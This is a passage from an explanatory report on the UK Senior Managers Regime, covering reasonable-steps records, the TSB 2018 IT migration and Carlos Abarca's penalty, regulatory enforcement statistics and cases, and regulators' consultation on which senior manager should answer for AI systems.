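He prepared well and argued his case, so his part in the decision looks reasonable. But he is still in charge of payments after the vote, and the duty also covers steps to stop a breach continuing. He could limit the number of payments, borrow staff from another team, or take the problem to the chair of the board's risk committee. If he did none of these things, his vote against the launch would not protect him for long. Under Rule 4 he might also have to tell the regulators about the shortage of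 staff. The guidance leaves open whether a manager in his position should ever refuse to carry out the decision, or resign.

The six who outvoted him may be safer. The duty applies only to people responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and a finance chief who voted to open probably was not responsible for checking payments, though the chief executive may well have been. So the duty can place the greatest burden on the one person who tried to prevent the breach, while it does not apply to some of the people who caused it.

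The accountable executive's position also depends on the minutes. If they record only that the committee approved the launch, a regulator who reads them three years later will see that seven people agreed, but not what steps he took.

### Why the records made at the time matter

The regulators judge what the manager did before the breach and while it continued. A breach by the firm allows them to bring a case against the manager but does not by itself make the manager liable, and the Prudential Regulation Authority does not intend to judge with hindsight. If the standard were based on outcomes, senior managers would be liable for the mistakes of thousands of employees, whom they could not all watch.

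One drawback of judging the process is that a manager who makes a careless decision but is lucky does not breach the duty of responsibility, because the firm has committed no breach. Conduct Rule 2 could in principle cover this case, but regulators rarely have a reason to investigate a launch that went well.

Investigations cover events from years earlier, and by then people have forgotten conversations or remember them in their own favour. The PRA therefore looks for board and committee minutes, emails, telephone recordings and correspondence with regulators, as well as interviewing people. The regulator has the burden of proof, but that burden is much easier to meet when a manager has no record of having asked a question. Where the evidence is mostly on paper, Parliament's 2016 choice about who bears the burden probably matters less than either side expected.

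A case from before the regime shows that a manager can avoid a penalty because of how they handled problems. The old Financial Services Authority tried to penalise John Pottage, a newly appointed chief executive. According to Citi, the tribunal examined how he had responded to operational and compliance problems as they arose, and found that he had taken reasonable steps.

Managers now keep such evidence in what the industry often calls a reasonable steps file. The regulators' lists suggest what belongs in it, and each item is easy to produce without much thought:

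| Document | What it can show | How to fill it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the area on taking up the role | What the manager knew at the start | Reuse a consultant's template |
| Record of delegation | Who did the work, and why they were suitable | Sign it once and never look at it again |
| Regular reports | What information reached the manager | Acknowledge receipt and ask nothing |
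| Minutes | Questions, answers and objections | Write that members "discussed and noted" the paper |
| Expert advice | An independent check | Ask a question so narrow that the answer must be favourable |
| List of problems and actions | Whether anybody followed them up | Close each item when its deadline arrives |

A file of this kind can prove that meetings took place and reports arrived without showing that the manager thought about them. Detail is better evidence that she did. In the lending case, a two-line email asking how many self-employed applicants the testers had included would help the manager more than a folder of acknowledged reports, because only somebody who had thought about the tests would send it. She would also need to wait for the reply before approving the launch, because otherwise the email would show that she knew what to ask and went ahead without the answer.

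## The TSB migration of 2018: a launch decision with signed attestations

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. Many customers then could not use their accounts. Before the move, the bank's executives had signed statements that their departments were ready. The regulators later fined the bank and its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, who had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2. Of the cases under the regime, his is the closest to a contested product launch. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to him, dated 13 April, describes what he signed and the information he had.

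TSB was part of Lloyds Banking Group until 2014 and continued to run on Lloyds's systems after that. Its contract let it stay on them until 2024, have another company run a copy of them, or migrate to a different platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by migrating it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run the new platform. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB, no major UK bank had attempted a migration of this scale and complexity, and TSB could not go back to the old system afterwards.

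### What Abarca was responsible for

Abarca knew SABIS, the supplier, well because he had run its Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015. When the Senior Managers Regime began the following March, he took the SMF18 role.

Three documents recorded his responsibility for the migration. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration programme. The responsibilities map made him accountable for building and carrying out the programme, and for managing how the executive committee made decisions about it. In the bank's risk register, he owned the risk that "migration causes operational instability". He and another senior manager also split responsibility for compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his part included the relationship with SABIS.

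One person was very closely tied to the migration, but the decision to launch was the board's, and the responsibilities map also gave every other member of the executive committee duties in the project.

### The missed date and the new plan

Sabadell wanted the migration finished by the end of 2017, so the planners chose 5 November 2017 and worked backwards. TSB later admitted that the date was "deliberately very ambitious" and "based on very little information". By September, testing was so late that the board asked for a new plan. Abarca, the named executive, was instrumental in the postponement and so helped to stop one premature launch.

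On 29 September TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, although the board did not approve the new plan until 24 October. Consultants had estimated that month that user acceptance testing, in which the bank's staff check that each function does what they need, would take until May 2018 at the current pace, or until the end of February if TSB cut the number of tests. Under the new plan, TSB would run slightly more tests than the consultants' reduced set but still expected to finish nearly all of them by the end of December.

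The plan included fifteen guiding principles meant to limit the risk of disruption. TSB departed from three of them:

| Principle | Why it mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer streams of work at the same time | A change to one part of the system can invalidate tests already done on another | Several kinds of testing ran side by side into April |
| Complete a clean trial transfer of customer data before the dress rehearsals | The rehearsals should start from a transfer that is known to work | TSB never completed one |
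| Hold a separate phase of regression testing, which repeats tests the system has already passed | Newer code may have broken something that used to work | TSB ran out of time and did some of the checks during other tests |

On 18 January 2018, three months before the launch, the bank's risk function, Risk Oversight, correctly warned the executive committee that an April migration would make it difficult to keep to these three principles. TSB accepted departures from the principles without working out how these would affect the risk of the whole programme.

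TSB was also under pressure not to delay. In January it learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its method of calculating how much capital it needed. In February Sabadell told investors that the migration would happen on 21 April. In March the PRA told TSB that if it missed the April date and a fallback in May, it would have to wait until at least August.

### The approval file

The board based its decision on a 972-page memorandum dated 14 April, known as the T3 memo. It described the programme's committees and who was accountable for what, and recommended that the bank proceed. The rest of its case relied on executives' attestations and the opinions of Risk Oversight and Internal Audit.

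Each department had to fill in a grid assessing five parts of the programme, such as data and infrastructure, against four standards. Staff answered questions for each cell and stored the evidence for their answers in a virtual data room. The executive in charge then signed an attestation that the department was ready and listed the remaining risks. The twelve attestations had identical wording, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

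In February the executives had agreed that the IT department would confirm the results of non-functional testing, which checks things such as how many customers can log in at once, and that the other executives would rely on its confirmation. The IT department produced its 65-page final report on the afternoon of 17 April, the day before the board met. The other departments received a two-page summary at 17:19 and used it to complete their attestations. Several signatures therefore relied on one department's account of its own tests, and nobody seems to have pointed this out to the board.

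TSB's Risk Oversight function supported the launch but wrote that there were "only a few gaps" in its reviews of testing. These included non-functional testing, regression testing and the trial of the live system with TSB's own staff, which the October plan had relied on to reduce the risk of disruption. The executive committee had also asked Risk Oversight to finish its work by 8 April, two weeks before the launch, partly because there would be no time to deal with any new problems it raised. Risk Oversight could still make observations after that date but apparently made none.

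Internal Audit was also satisfied, but it had checked the final non-functional test results without reviewing the data behind them. In February it had also stopped asking for evidence that SABIS kept accurate records of the system it was building. Senior people in the IT department thought this was premature, but the auditors did not hear about their doubts. "I'll stay quiet with audit," someone wrote in an internal email, though they still wanted to press for the information.

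The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that anyone had specifically discussed the limits of these opinions with the board. The limits of Risk Oversight's opinion were documented, but a phrase like "only a few gaps" does not prompt a director to ask what the gaps are.

### From the supplier's letter to the vote

TSB had asked SABIS for assurance that the new platform would meet its service targets, and Abarca received a letter in reply on 5 April. SABIS wrote that some tests would finish "in the next week or so" and that it did not expect them to raise any concerns. It considered four of the platform's 85 subcontractors critical. Three had confirmed in writing that they were ready, and SABIS expected the fourth to do the same.

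SABIS had asked the subcontractors for these confirmations only the day before and did not pass them directly to TSB at the time. All but one included caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

On 10 April the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice that TSB was leaving, which would end TSB's right to a copy of the old system. None of the attestations was complete. In response to a short paper on how the programme had departed from its principles, the directors asked the executives for an overall assessment of whether the testing was "appropriate and reasonable". They were told they would have it on 18 April. The directors were right to ask for the assessment, but the board approved the notice without it, and TSB served the notice on 12 April, giving up its main alternative.

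On 13 April the PRA told TSB that, if it went ahead, it should clearly explain which risks it had accepted and why. The T3 memo, dated the following day, listed many risks and remedies. But TSB had not recognised that its performance tests left a risk uncovered, so it could not tell the board it had accepted that risk.

Abarca signed his attestation on 17 April. In the paragraph on SABIS, he stated that the supplier was prepared and that it had confirmed it would have met its obligations by the launch. He concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The outstanding tests mentioned in the letter finished the same day. In the twelve days since the letter, Abarca had not asked SABIS for an updated version or for further formal assurance from the critical subcontractors.

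When the board met on 18 April, eight of the twelve attestations were complete, and eight essential functions still had to pass their tests or get a workaround. The directors discussed these problems and the PRA's concerns, and were satisfied. They empowered a sub-committee to authorise the launch, which it did the next day after receiving a memo confirming that the remaining attestations were complete and that the functions were either fixed or had a suitable alternative.

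The board had not seen the SABIS letter, which was in the data room but not in its papers. Much of what would have helped the directors existed somewhere:

| What a director might have wanted to know | Where it was |
|---|---|
| TSB had departed from three guiding principles | In a paper for the meeting of 10 April |
| Risk Oversight had seen little of some important tests | In its opinion, as "a few gaps" |
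| The performance tests used only one of the two data centres | In the 65-page test report, but not in the two-page summary |
| SABIS's letter described unfinished tests and expected results | In the data room |
| The subcontractors had attached caveats | In confirmations held by SABIS |
| Why TSB had tested only one data centre | Nowhere, because nobody had documented the decision |

### Attesting to facts and attesting to expectations

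A reader can check an attestation to a fact, such as "SABIS finished these tests on 17 April and I have read the results", and if it is untrue, it was untrue on the day it was signed. An attestation to an expectation, such as "SABIS tells me it will be ready", is much harder to fault, because SABIS may sincerely have expected to be ready even though the system later failed.

Abarca's paragraph mostly passed on SABIS's expectation and added his own satisfaction with it. Both may have been genuine. The PRA found no dishonesty, lack of integrity, or deliberate or reckless breach. It objected that Abarca's paragraph did not include an attestation to any steps SABIS had taken, apart from sending the letter.

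According to the PRA's notice to TSB, only a SABIS employee could have attested to SABIS's work. But Abarca could have attested to his own checks by stating which results he had read, which caveats remained and what he had asked the suppliers. He would have had to make those checks before he could truthfully sign such a statement, which is the best argument for requiring one.

Expectations still belong in a launch file, because every launch depends on a forecast, but the file should identify them as forecasts. Abarca's paragraph presented SABIS's readiness as settled and left out the letter that would have shown how much of it was a prediction. The directors could have asked to see the letter, but the paragraph's wording gave them little reason to.

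A better paragraph probably would not have stopped the launch, though. The tests mentioned in the letter were finished by 17 April, so an updated letter might truthfully have reported good news. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but no tribunal examined that claim because he settled.

### What went wrong on 22 April

The customer data transferred successfully, but the new system's two data centres had configuration errors. The centres were supposed to share customers between them and take over from each other if one failed. Because of the errors, the system could log a customer in at one centre and send the next request to the other, which had no record of the login. Customers saw messages that their session had expired. For periods in the first week, nobody could use the app or internet banking. People turned to the telephone lines and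 branches, which had technical faults of their own and could not cope with the numbers.

TSB had planned to test the system's performance with both data centres running, and a testing committee confirmed this on 28 February. The bank then accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. The full test would have taken cash machines and other live services offline for three or four hours, and TSB reasoned that if one centre could carry the load, two would manage easily. That reasoning holds for capacity, but testing one centre cannot show whether the two work together.

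The IT department regarded the decision to test only one data centre as purely technical, so nobody took it through the proper committee, documented it or reported it upwards. The final test report mentioned that the tests had used one centre, but as a reason to expect better performance after the launch. A full test might have revealed some of the configuration errors beforehand, although the PRA does not claim that it would have.

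The disruption affected all 550 branches and about 1.9 million customers. According to the FCA's notice, *TSB Bank plc* (2022), TSB received 225,492 complaints up to April 2019 and returned to normal business on 10 December 2018.

### The independent review and TSB's reply

TSB's board commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) and published it on 19 November 2019. The review found that the platform was not ready to support all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes its conclusion that the bank "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete". The lawyers wrote that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but had left out certain "common sense challenges". *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reports that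 the review also criticised the bank's technology chief for failing to alert management to problems after an "ill-judged" assessment.

BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* describes the tests as having taken place only offline. According to the PRA's later, more precise account, most non-functional tests ran in the live environment, but the performance tests used a single data centre. In both accounts, the missing test was one across the two data centres. The BBC reports that TSB accepted that such a test might have found the problem in advance.

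In its published reply, TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review. The bank argued that the lawyers had given too little weight to the inconsistent configuration of the data centres, which the specification had required to be identical. It said the board had relied on "a significant volume of objective evidence". In this evidence it included the executives' attestations, assurances from SABIS and other suppliers, nine successful rehearsals and transition events, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. It also said the board had seen nothing to suggest disruption on this scale.

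TSB was still under investigation when it wrote this, so it had good reason to stress how much evidence the board had seen. The claim is probably true, but it is more worrying than the bank intended, because the board counted Abarca's paragraph as objective evidence along with the rehearsals and the pilot. The rehearsals and the pilot provided evidence about the system, but the paragraph showed only what SABIS expected and what Abarca thought of it.

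### The penalties

The PRA based Abarca's penalty on his income from TSB in the tax year before the breach ended:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove any profit from the breach | None found |
| Take 15% of his income of £777,356.86 for the seriousness of the breach | £116,600, after rounding |
| Adjust for aggravating or mitigating factors | No change |
| Increase for deterrence | No change |
| Subtract 30% for settling early | £81,620 |

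The PRA chose 15% because of his seniority, the length of the breach and the harm to customers. It also noted that he had a clean record and had not acted dishonestly. After the discount, he paid about a tenth of one year's income.

In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB itself £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. The fines totalled £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million by the same 30% discount. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to FX News Group's *FCA, PRA impose £48.65m fine on TSB for operational resilience failings*. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the total cost at £366 million for repairs and compensation claims, and adds that the chief executive lost his job.

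### What the names made possible

The named responsibilities did help the PRA afterwards. In its notice, the PRA could start with Abarca's duty to supervise SABIS, move to the letter he received and then to the paragraph he signed, and state at each point what he should have done. He could not plausibly argue that the supplier was someone else's responsibility. The PRA would surely have identified the chief information officer without the regime, but the documents showed exactly which part of the outsourcing he was responsible for.

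The PRA penalised Abarca for his supervision of SABIS, not for the decision to test only one data centre, which was more closely connected to the errors that locked customers out. The notice gives no reason for this. Missing records may be part of the reason, since naming an executive on a responsibilities map is of limited use when nobody has recorded the decision.

Naming an accountable executive did much less before the launch than after it. By April 2018 Abarca had been the named executive for the SABIS relationship for two years, yet the directors voted without seeing the supplier's letter, its caveats or the reason for the missing test. One case cannot show how the bank would have behaved without the regime, and Abarca may have pressed for the 2017 postponement partly because he knew he would have to answer for a failure.

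## What has been enforced since 2016

Abarca's fine is one of very few penalties that UK regulators have imposed on senior managers for the way they ran their part of a firm. The FCA's annual enforcement data don't separate senior managers from other individuals, so much of what outsiders know comes from Freedom of Information requests. Some of these come from law firms and consultants, whose clients want to know how likely an investigation is.

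### Investigations into senior managers

One answer from the FCA covers the period up to 28 March 2022. A later answer from the FCA covers January 2022 to the autumn of 2024. Together they give this series:

| Year | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from March) | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 13 | 5 |
| 2019 | 15 | 2 |
| 2020 | 15 | 11 |
| 2021 | 14 | 3 |
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 |
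| 2024 (to autumn) | 1 | 16 |

The FCA had 47 of these investigations open on 28 March 2022, and 23 in November 2024.

Most closed investigations ended without a penalty. Of the 24 that the FCA had closed by March 2022, 20 ended without formal action, two with a fine or public censure, one with a ban and one with an undertaking (a written promise to do or stop doing something). Of the 30 closed from January 2022 to autumn 2024, 28 ended without formal action and two with a fine or censure. Three cases are counted in both periods, so about 45 of 51, or nearly nine in ten, ended without formal action.

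Some of the 45 managers may still have done something wrong, because the FCA uses the same label for cases with too little evidence and for cases it dealt with in another way, such as through its supervisors. The figure is also weak evidence that senior managers are especially hard to catch, since 32 of the 33 cases closed by March 2022 among staff below that level ended the same way. Weak cases probably also finish sooner than strong ones, which would make the early results look worse than the final ones.

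Only a minority of the investigations concerned poor management. Of the 23 open in late 2024, the FCA listed seven mainly under honesty, integrity and reputation, three under misleading statements, three under systems and controls, and three under "Senior Manager failings".

The FCA's *Information on enforcement investigations into senior managers* (2022) reports that 81,305 people held senior manager roles in April 2022, so the 47 open cases amounted to about one for every 1,700 managers. The proportion has since fallen to about 0.02% of the roles held, or one in 5,000, according to Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA*.

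New cases rose again after a low in 2024. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* reports that the FCA opened investigations into seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, between 1 November 2024 and 31 July 2025. Ashurst suspects from their roles that they work at smaller firms. The FCA's *Enforcement data* for 2026 gives only the total number of individuals under investigation, which fell from 259 on 31 March 2025 to 218 a year later.

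### Why the published counts differ

Much of the confusion arises because sources count different things. In *Senior manager misconduct investigations halve in 2021*, Gulliver-Needham reported six "enforcement operations" by mid-November of that year, whereas the FCA later counted 14 senior managers for the whole year. Macfarlanes' *FCA enforcement data 2024/2025 unpacked* explains that one operation can cover several people and firms, so both figures may be right. Similarly, the FCA (2020) counted 34 investigations by September 2020 in which at least one subject was a senior manager, while its later series already has 37 senior managers by the end of 2019.

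The FCA was investigating 374 individuals in March 2022, but that total mainly reflects the older Approved Persons rules, which cover most conduct from before a firm joined the regime. The FCA's figures also exclude investigations by the PRA, which brought the cases against Abarca and Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank.

The table has 90 investigations opened and 52 closed, which should leave 38 open, not 23. The later answer covered only investigations into breaches of the regime and left out two cases from which the FCA had dropped such breaches, but this does not obviously explain a gap of 15. The FCA has also admitted small errors in another series, where it corrected the number of individuals it began investigating in 2023 from 49 to 48. The trend is reliable enough, but a difference of two or three between years means little.

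### The published cases

These are the main cases with a published outcome. The last column runs from the start of the conduct.

| Person and firm | Conduct | Rule or ground | Penalty | Years to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays (2018) | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | Individual Conduct Rule 2 (skill, care and diligence) | £642,430 | 2 |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB (2023) | Relied on a supplier's assurance without enough checking | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 | £81,620 | 5 |
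| Iain Hunter, Wyelands Bank (2024) | Breaches of lending limits, poor records | Conduct rules, reasonable steps | About £119,000 | Over 3 |
| Kristo Käärmann, Wise (2024) | Did not tell the FCA about a tax penalty | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | £350,000 | 3 |
| Jes Staley, Barclays (2025) | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA | Individual Conduct Rules 1 and 3, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | £1.1 million, ban | Nearly 6 |
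| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust (2026, provisional) | Did not disclose a foreign investigation, a sanction and frozen accounts | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 and its older equivalent | £99,600 | About 8 |
| Paul Taylor, Blue Horizon (2026) | Falsified documents while trying to buy a bank | Individual Conduct Rule 1 (integrity) | £489,000, ban | Under 5 |
| Esmeralda Toni, Blue Horizon (2026) | Helped Taylor to falsify them | Individual Conduct Rule 1 | £121,200, ban | Under 5 |
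| Howard Duckett, Beauforce (2026) | Lied in court, did not report his disqualification as a director | Lack of honesty and integrity | Ban | About 6 |
| Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, SVS Securities (2026) | Managed the firm badly at customers' expense | Older Statement of Principle 6 | £56,400, ban | 8 |
| Jeffrey Dawkins, Vector Wealth (2026) | Acted as a front for a disqualified director | Dishonesty | £269,333, ban | 7 |

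According to a May 2026 Mondaq article, regulators have brought no case under the duty of responsibility, the statutory ground that requires a breach by the firm. This is probably right, since none of the penalties in the table appears to rest on that ground, but there is no official count to confirm it. When asked in 2022, the FCA said it does not categorise its investigations by the rules involved.

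Parliament argued at length over the burden of proof for a power that regulators do not seem to have used. The simplest explanation is that Conduct Rule 2 offers them an easier route to nearly the same result.

### Staley and the anonymous letter

Staley was chief executive of Barclays in June 2016, when the bank received an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior recruit and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who wrote it. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA jointly fined him because he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter.

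The case bears directly on honest records, though it involved neither concealment from a regulator nor a failure to supervise. If a chief executive tries to identify the author of a written complaint, other employees have a reason not to put their doubts in writing. The fine punished the search, but an employee with a doubt still has to guess how the next chief executive would react.

### Concealment from regulators

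Most of the cases in the table involve deceiving a regulator or keeping something from it. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. The bank replied in a letter approved by Staley that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays. Emails from Staley's previous job at JPMorgan contradicted the first statement. To dispute the second, the FCA cited contact between the two men in October 2015, shortly before he joined. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

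Barclays had relied on Staley for facts about himself. The TSB board had a similar problem when it relied on a paragraph in which Abarca passed on what a supplier had told him, although nobody found that he had deliberately misled anyone.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, began investigating Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, in December 2017 and sanctioned him in June 2019. According to Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*, he did not tell the FCA about either event until December 2021, and left both out of application forms he submitted for the bank. He also failed to disclose that Venezuela's financial intelligence unit had frozen his accounts there in 2019. The FCA learned of the freeze in January 2023 from a Spanish-language online article, and needed two rounds of letters to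 get the details.

The FCA considered Fuenmayor negligent but still fit to work in the industry, and set his fine at 10% of his relevant income. By July 2026 he had referred the decision to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings are provisional. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, compares his case with those of Staley and Kristo Käärmann, the head of the payments company Wise.

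Leaving a fact out of a firm's own files gives little protection if somebody else has recorded it, and in several of these cases the decisive record was outside the manager's control. JPMorgan held the emails, a foreign regulator had issued the sanction against Fuenmayor, and the High Court had already found that Duckett lied under oath and blamed a person who did not exist.

The practical lesson for an honest manager is to record her decision about disclosure as well as the facts. A dated note would set out when she learned of the problem, whom she asked about reporting it and what they advised. The note would not excuse a wrong decision, but it would help to show that she had made a mistake and was not hiding anything. That difference greatly affects the penalty. Fuenmayor received no ban, while the FCA banned Dawkins after finding that he had dishonestly told it he was still running Vector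 Wealth. It also increased his fine because he had not cooperated with the investigation, according to the FCA's *Former chief executive banned after misconduct led to £4m losses*.

Managers now have more guidance on what to disclose. Simmons & Simmons reports that the disclosure duty under Conduct Rule 4 is ongoing and may extend to personal matters. A manager can also breach Conduct Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm makes its required disclosures to the regulators.

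### Failure to take reasonable steps

Iain Hunter was chief executive of Wyelands Bank, which kept poor records and broke the rules on large exposures. These rules limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers, so that a single default does not sink it. The PRA publicly censured Wyelands but did not fine it, because the bank was winding down and short of money. Hunter was fined, and Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* points out that he got no such allowance.

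A&O Shearman reports that Hunter at various times did some or all of the work of the chief executive, the finance chief and the chief risk officer, which it says perhaps makes the case unusual. Each of those roles normally provides a check on the others. When one person holds all three, the approvals on file may all reflect that person's opinion, so the manager needs evidence that somebody independent looked at the decision.

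Poor record-keeping was one of the failings at Wyelands. A missing document usually just leaves a manager with less evidence of having taken reasonable steps, but where the rules require the document, its absence can be part of the breach.

In one of two other cases at smaller firms, the FCA (2026) found that Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, the chief executive of SVS Securities, failed to challenge a decision to deduct 10% from the value of customers' bonds when they sold them. The deduction earned the firm £359,800. A written objection would have been useful evidence for him if he had followed it up.

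Kadir Kanizi of Vector Wealth did not make sure that investors received proper warnings about high-risk bonds. The FCA banned him from senior management roles and fined him £20,000, reduced from £80,096 because of financial hardship. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) concludes from the action against Vector Wealth's two executives that managers remain accountable for the duties in their statement of responsibilities even if they understand it poorly.

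Cases about reasonable steps depend on records that the manager made or received at the time. The regulator has to work out what the manager knew and asked, then persuade a tribunal that a competent person would have asked more. This is slower and easier to contest than proving concealment, where the regulator can often compare the manager's statement with a document that contradicts it. That probably helps explain why the table has more cases of concealment.

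### Fewer and faster investigations

Since 2023 the FCA has deliberately reduced its caseload. According to Ashurst, the number of open cases against firms and individuals fell from 591 around the time Therese Chambers and Steve Smart took over enforcement, in the first half of 2023, to 376 in July 2025. Some of the reduction came from dropping old cases. FStech's *FCA ‘closes 100 investigations’ without taking further action*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the FCA closed 91 investigations without action between March 2023 and March 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer links the same policy to the FCA opening only one senior manager case in the first ten months of 2024.

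The FCA wants to concentrate on fewer cases and finish them sooner. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months. In 2025/26, 56% of the operations it closed ended in enforcement action, up from 42% a year earlier. But the number that ended in action fell from 34 to 20 because it closed far fewer operations. The percentage probably rose in large part because the clear-out had ended.

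Of the 36 operations the FCA closed in 2025/26, 15 had lasted more than five years. Ashurst gives an average of 62 months for the 101 investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025. Many of the old operations still open are criminal cases, and the FCA can't do much about delays in the courts.

The FCA still targets individuals. It opened 23 operations between June and December 2025, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond*, and six of them centre on individuals, according to Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch*. The matters under investigation include suspected fraud, false information and failures of personal oversight.

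Speed helps in cases about reasonable steps, because witnesses remember more after one year than after five. But a regulator that wants quick results has a reason to choose cases that are easy to prove. Ashurst believes that, among regulated firms, the FCA keeps picking cases where the firm has clearly admitted wrongdoing, so much of the work is documenting the breaches and negotiating the penalty. A disputed committee decision, with reasonable arguments on both sides and minutes that record little, is poorly suited to a 16-month investigation. The new policy may well produce more bans for lying and fewer cases like Abarca's.

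### Does the regime work by deterrence?

Regulators argue that the regime works without many penalties. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said it had improved standards without "a huge amount of very aggressive enforcement", according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. On this view, managers take more care when they know exactly what they answer for, and firms deal with most problems themselves. In *The SMCR, five years on*, Rundle (2021) partly agreed, writing that many senior managers had found their clearer responsibilities "a sobering incentive", though the kind of enforcement case the regime's designers had in mind had yet to appear.

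Critics see the lack of cases as the regime's failure. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* uses the 2022 figures to question whether the regime has got through the "accountability firewall", the Parliamentary Commission's term for executives sheltering behind collective decisions. Jones (2022), in *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms*, quotes the view that the regime "currently lacks bite". Her figures came from Bovill, a compliance consultancy that has some interest in people fearing the regulator.

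Firms must report staff they discipline for breaking the conduct rules. According to City AM, they made 15,453 such reports from 2022 to 2024, of which only 96 concerned senior managers. Senior managers may behave better than their staff, or have fewer dealings with customers in which to break a rule. But firms also find it uncomfortable to discipline the people who run them, and that probably explains much of the difference.

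Cases are scarce partly because most firms joined the regime only in December 2019. Investigations have often lasted about five years, so misconduct from 2021 would only now be reaching an outcome. The FCA's 2026 case against Hadjigeorgiou still used an older rule because his conduct dated from 2018 and 2019. This explanation is weaker for the big banks, which joined in 2016. Abarca's is the only case in the table about how a senior manager at a large bank ran his area, and the PRA has fined nobody else for a launch that a whole board approved. The critics have the stronger argument about enforcement against collective decisions.

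The number of investigations does not show whether the regime prevents misconduct, because it also depends on the FCA's policy. New senior manager cases fell from 11 in 2023 to one in the first ten months of 2024 because the FCA had changed that policy.

The FCA's closed cases could provide better evidence. If deterrence works, the FCA probably closed many of them because the manager could show they had taken sensible steps. If the firewall still stands, it probably closed many because nobody could establish who had decided what, as happened in the UBS investigation that Lord McFall described to Parliament. The FCA could publish the number of closures for each reason without naming anyone.

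Researchers could also use the regime's staggered start to test whether it prevents failures. Banks joined in March 2016 and insurers in December 2018, so for almost three years banks had named senior managers under the new rules and insurers did not. If the regime does prevent failures, serious customer complaints should have fallen at banks compared with insurers over that period. Firms' own reports of misconduct would be a worse measure, because a stricter regime may make firms report more. Even with complaints, the comparison would need care, because banks and insurers differ in many other ways.

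A third kind of evidence is what happens to the responsible manager after a regulator penalises a firm. In 2026 the PRA fined the Bank of London Group and its parent company £2 million, reduced from £12 million because of financial hardship. It found that a senior manager had falsified documents to mislead the regulator about the bank's capital. Simmons & Simmons had seen no action against that manager by April. Action may still follow, as the PRA fined Abarca four months after it fined TSB. If it doesn't, the accountability firewall cannot be the reason, because the PRA already knows who falsified the documents.

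## AI systems launched by UK banks and insurers

The Senior Managers Regime already applies to some AI launches, though no published case under it concerns an AI system. When a British bank or insurer uses AI to approve loans, assess claims or talk to customers, its senior managers are accountable for the result, as they are for everything else in their areas. No rule assigns AI to a particular senior manager, but in October 2022 the regulators asked whether there should be such a rule.

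### Should one senior manager answer for AI?

In the discussion paper DP5/22, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether a new prescribed responsibility for AI, given to one senior manager, would help firms govern it. They had good reason to ask, because when several groups contribute to a system, each can assume that another is overseeing the whole. A system that sets loan prices, for example, may combine data from one department, software from another and a model from an outside supplier, while a fourth group deals with the borrowers.

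The regulators received 54 responses from regulated firms, trade bodies and other businesses. According to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), the joint summary of the responses, most opposed the new responsibility. Several respondents argued that a firm uses AI in too many ways for one person to be responsible for them all, or that existing responsibilities cover those uses. Many wanted the people who run each business area to stay accountable for the AI they use. Some objected to a rule specific to one technology, and two feared that the role would overburden the chief operations officer, who would probably get it. A minority liked the idea because it would give somebody a reason to oversee AI properly. Two respondents added that regulators would have a single person to contact.

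Most respondents were businesses that would have had to comply, so their opposition is not surprising. Their point about the number of uses is still strong, because one person who answered for a chatbot, a fraud filter and a pricing model might know little about any of them. But the objection does not settle who should answer for each system, and a firm that rejects a single owner has to decide that for every system.

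Respondents were much keener on guidance. Most wanted the regulators to explain what reasonable steps mean for AI, provided it was practical. Three thought guidance could duplicate what already exists or cause confusion. The summary contained no proposals, and the regulators have not created the new responsibility.

### Several managers for one system

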